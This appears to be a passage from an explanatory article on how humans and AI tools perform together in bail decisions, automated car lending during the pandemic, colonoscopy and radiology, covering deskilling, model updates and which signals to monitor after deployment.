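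Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing people without a deposit and requiring cash bail. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. Across the 1,891 cases they analysed, the judge disagreed with the algorithm 30% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 25% of the time after seeing it. The advice did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

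The ranges for the algorithm alone were narrow enough to show that it would have demanded bail needlessly more often than the judge did. These results are interim and concern a simple scoring formula, so they provide little evidence about a modern credit model. But the method works for any AI whose recommendations the researchers can compute for the same cases, and they also used it to test a large language model. A bank could use the data from one trial to assess next year's model before any officer sees it.

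### When the economy changes

A test shows how a team performs under the conditions at the time. Sarah Khoei's *When Models Fail* shows what can happen to an automated lending system when conditions change suddenly. It compares American car loans approved by software with those approved by human underwriters, before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Lenders usually automate the easier applications, so a simple comparison of default rates would favour the software. Khoei therefore used credit-score cut-offs at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. At a score of 720, the share of loans that Nissan automated jumped by 16 percentage points. Volkswagen's share jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off are much alike, so any difference in their default rates is probably due to whether software or a person assessed them.

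The estimated effect of automation is the change in the default rate divided by the change in the automated share. If crossing a cut-off raised the automated share by 10 percentage points and the default rate by 0.5 points, the estimate would be 5 points. Khoei used about 180,000 loans to compare this effect before and after the pandemic began.

Before the pandemic, software and underwriters did about equally well near the cut-offs. Afterwards, automated loans did worse relative to the underwriters' loans, by these amounts:

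| Default within | Change for automated loans (points) | Average default rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +3.6 | 0.3% |
| 24 months | +9.1 | 1.4% |
| 36 months | +14.3 | 2.7% |

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The estimates are many times the average default rate, and scaling up a small difference also magnifies any error in it. In a second comparison, which gave smaller estimates, defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that automated everything than at lenders that also used underwriters. The early increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores. But the two groups of lenders also differ in other ways.

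Khoei suggests that the underwriters adapted while the models kept applying past patterns. Government payments and pauses on debt had temporarily raised many credit scores, and underwriters could discount such scores or anticipate layoffs in a particular industry. Compared with the automated loans, the underwriters' loans became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value, which fits this explanation, though nobody observed the underwriters' reasoning. Lenders also charged relatively more for automated loans, which may have caused some of the defaults. The study doesn't measure whether the underwriters' caution increased lenders' profit, only whether borrowers defaulted.

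Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting shifted some work to people, but the automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Their underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take long to train. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a month and automates 6,000. Moving half of those to people would raise the underwriters' workload from 4,000 to 7,000, an increase of 75%. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to take over any of the work.

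The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders updated their models with new repayment data. A bank that wants people as a fallback therefore has to employ enough of them in normal times and give them regular cases. It also needs warning signs that appear before defaults, such as missed first payments or a sudden change in applicants' incomes and credit scores.

### Whether people lose their skills

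People can also become worse at working without the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

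The researchers looked only at those unaided examinations. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the roughly three months after it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues think that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. But there are other possible explanations:

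- The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tiredness or shorter examinations could explain the fall.
- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that differences between the patients probably remain even after the statistical adjustment.
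- The study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.
- Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. The study is a good reason to check for a loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that AI causes one.

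A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
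|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the fall in Poland. The Polish trial also measured doctors who were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Even then, a hospital that uses AI every day could still see that harm when the system fails and its doctors have to work without it.

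In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived. In the later period, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it. A test that compared only the two later rates would make the AI seem helpful, even though both are lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection rate had already fallen. Zhou objects that this depends on whether the unaided doctors in each trial had also been using the AI. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring its doctors' detection rates before any of them start using the AI.

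Trainees face a different risk. If they use AI from the start, they may never acquire the skill, which Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) call never-skilling in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*. Early evidence is mildly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. Doctors who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes need their existing skills now, although Oettl and colleagues argue that losing such skills becomes a legitimate concern only when AI fully automates a task.

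### When the model changes

Users gradually learn where an AI tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose a hospital's AI makes most of its mistakes on X-rays taken at the bedside. The radiologists know this and correct 70% of its errors on those images, but only 10% of its errors on standard X-rays. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they never change a correct answer. The table shows the errors per 1,000 images before and after an update if the radiologists keep correcting errors at the same rates.

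| | AI's errors on bedside X-rays | AI's errors on standard X-rays | AI's errors in total | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 20 | 120 | 48 |
| New model | 20 | 70 | 90 | 69 |

The new AI model makes 30 fewer errors, but the team makes 21 more, because the radiologists keep checking the images that the model usually gets right. They may take a long time to notice this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to use a language model's past failures to predict where it will fail next.

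Before an update, a hospital should run the old and new models on the same logged cases and list those that only the old one got right. If these cases have something in common, the hospital can warn its radiologists about it. It should then give the new model to a random group of users first and compare their final decisions with those of colleagues still using the old one. It should test a new alert threshold the same way, since that also changes which errors reach users. The contract should forbid the supplier from changing the model without notice, because that would make these tests impossible.

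### What to watch

After launch, the hospital or bank should keep measuring how well the AI performs on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when an independent check found an AUC of only 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The hospital or bank should also track four signals about the people and the team.

| Signal | How to measure it |
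|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of final decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation |
| Override success | Share of overrides that turn out to be correct |
| Error rates by group | Missed cases and false alarms for each group of patients or applicants |
| Performance without AI | Accuracy on a sample of cases that people decide unaided |

The override rate can be measured without waiting for outcomes, but it is hard to interpret. As in the study of lung clots, a fall may mean that users have learned that the AI is reliable or that they have stopped checking its advice. A sudden change is a reason to look at individual cases. It can follow an update, a new type of patient or a heavier workload.

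Override success shows whether overriding the AI improves the team's decisions. In the invented log, the doctor overrode the AI ten times and was right four times. She needed to be right five times to match the AI, so the team scored two points lower than the AI alone. Checking only the overrides would miss six of the team's 14 errors, in which the doctor and the AI had agreed from the start, so independent specialists should also reread some cases of agreement.

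The bank or hospital should break down error rates by type of case, such as bedside X-rays or self-employed applicants, and by age, sex and ethnicity where the law allows it to record them. With 200 cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so for small groups it may have to combine several months of data before it can draw a conclusion.

To measure how well doctors perform without AI, a hospital has to plan a sample of unaided cases, because there may be none left once the system is in routine use. Detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28% to 22%, takes about 810 unaided examinations in each period. A hospital that does 16,000 colonoscopies a year could get roughly that many in a year by switching the AI off for a random 5% of them. If the AI clearly helps patients, switching it off is hard to justify. For scans, the hospital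 can instead have its doctors read old images with known outcomes without the AI, mixed into their normal work so that they don't treat them as an exam.
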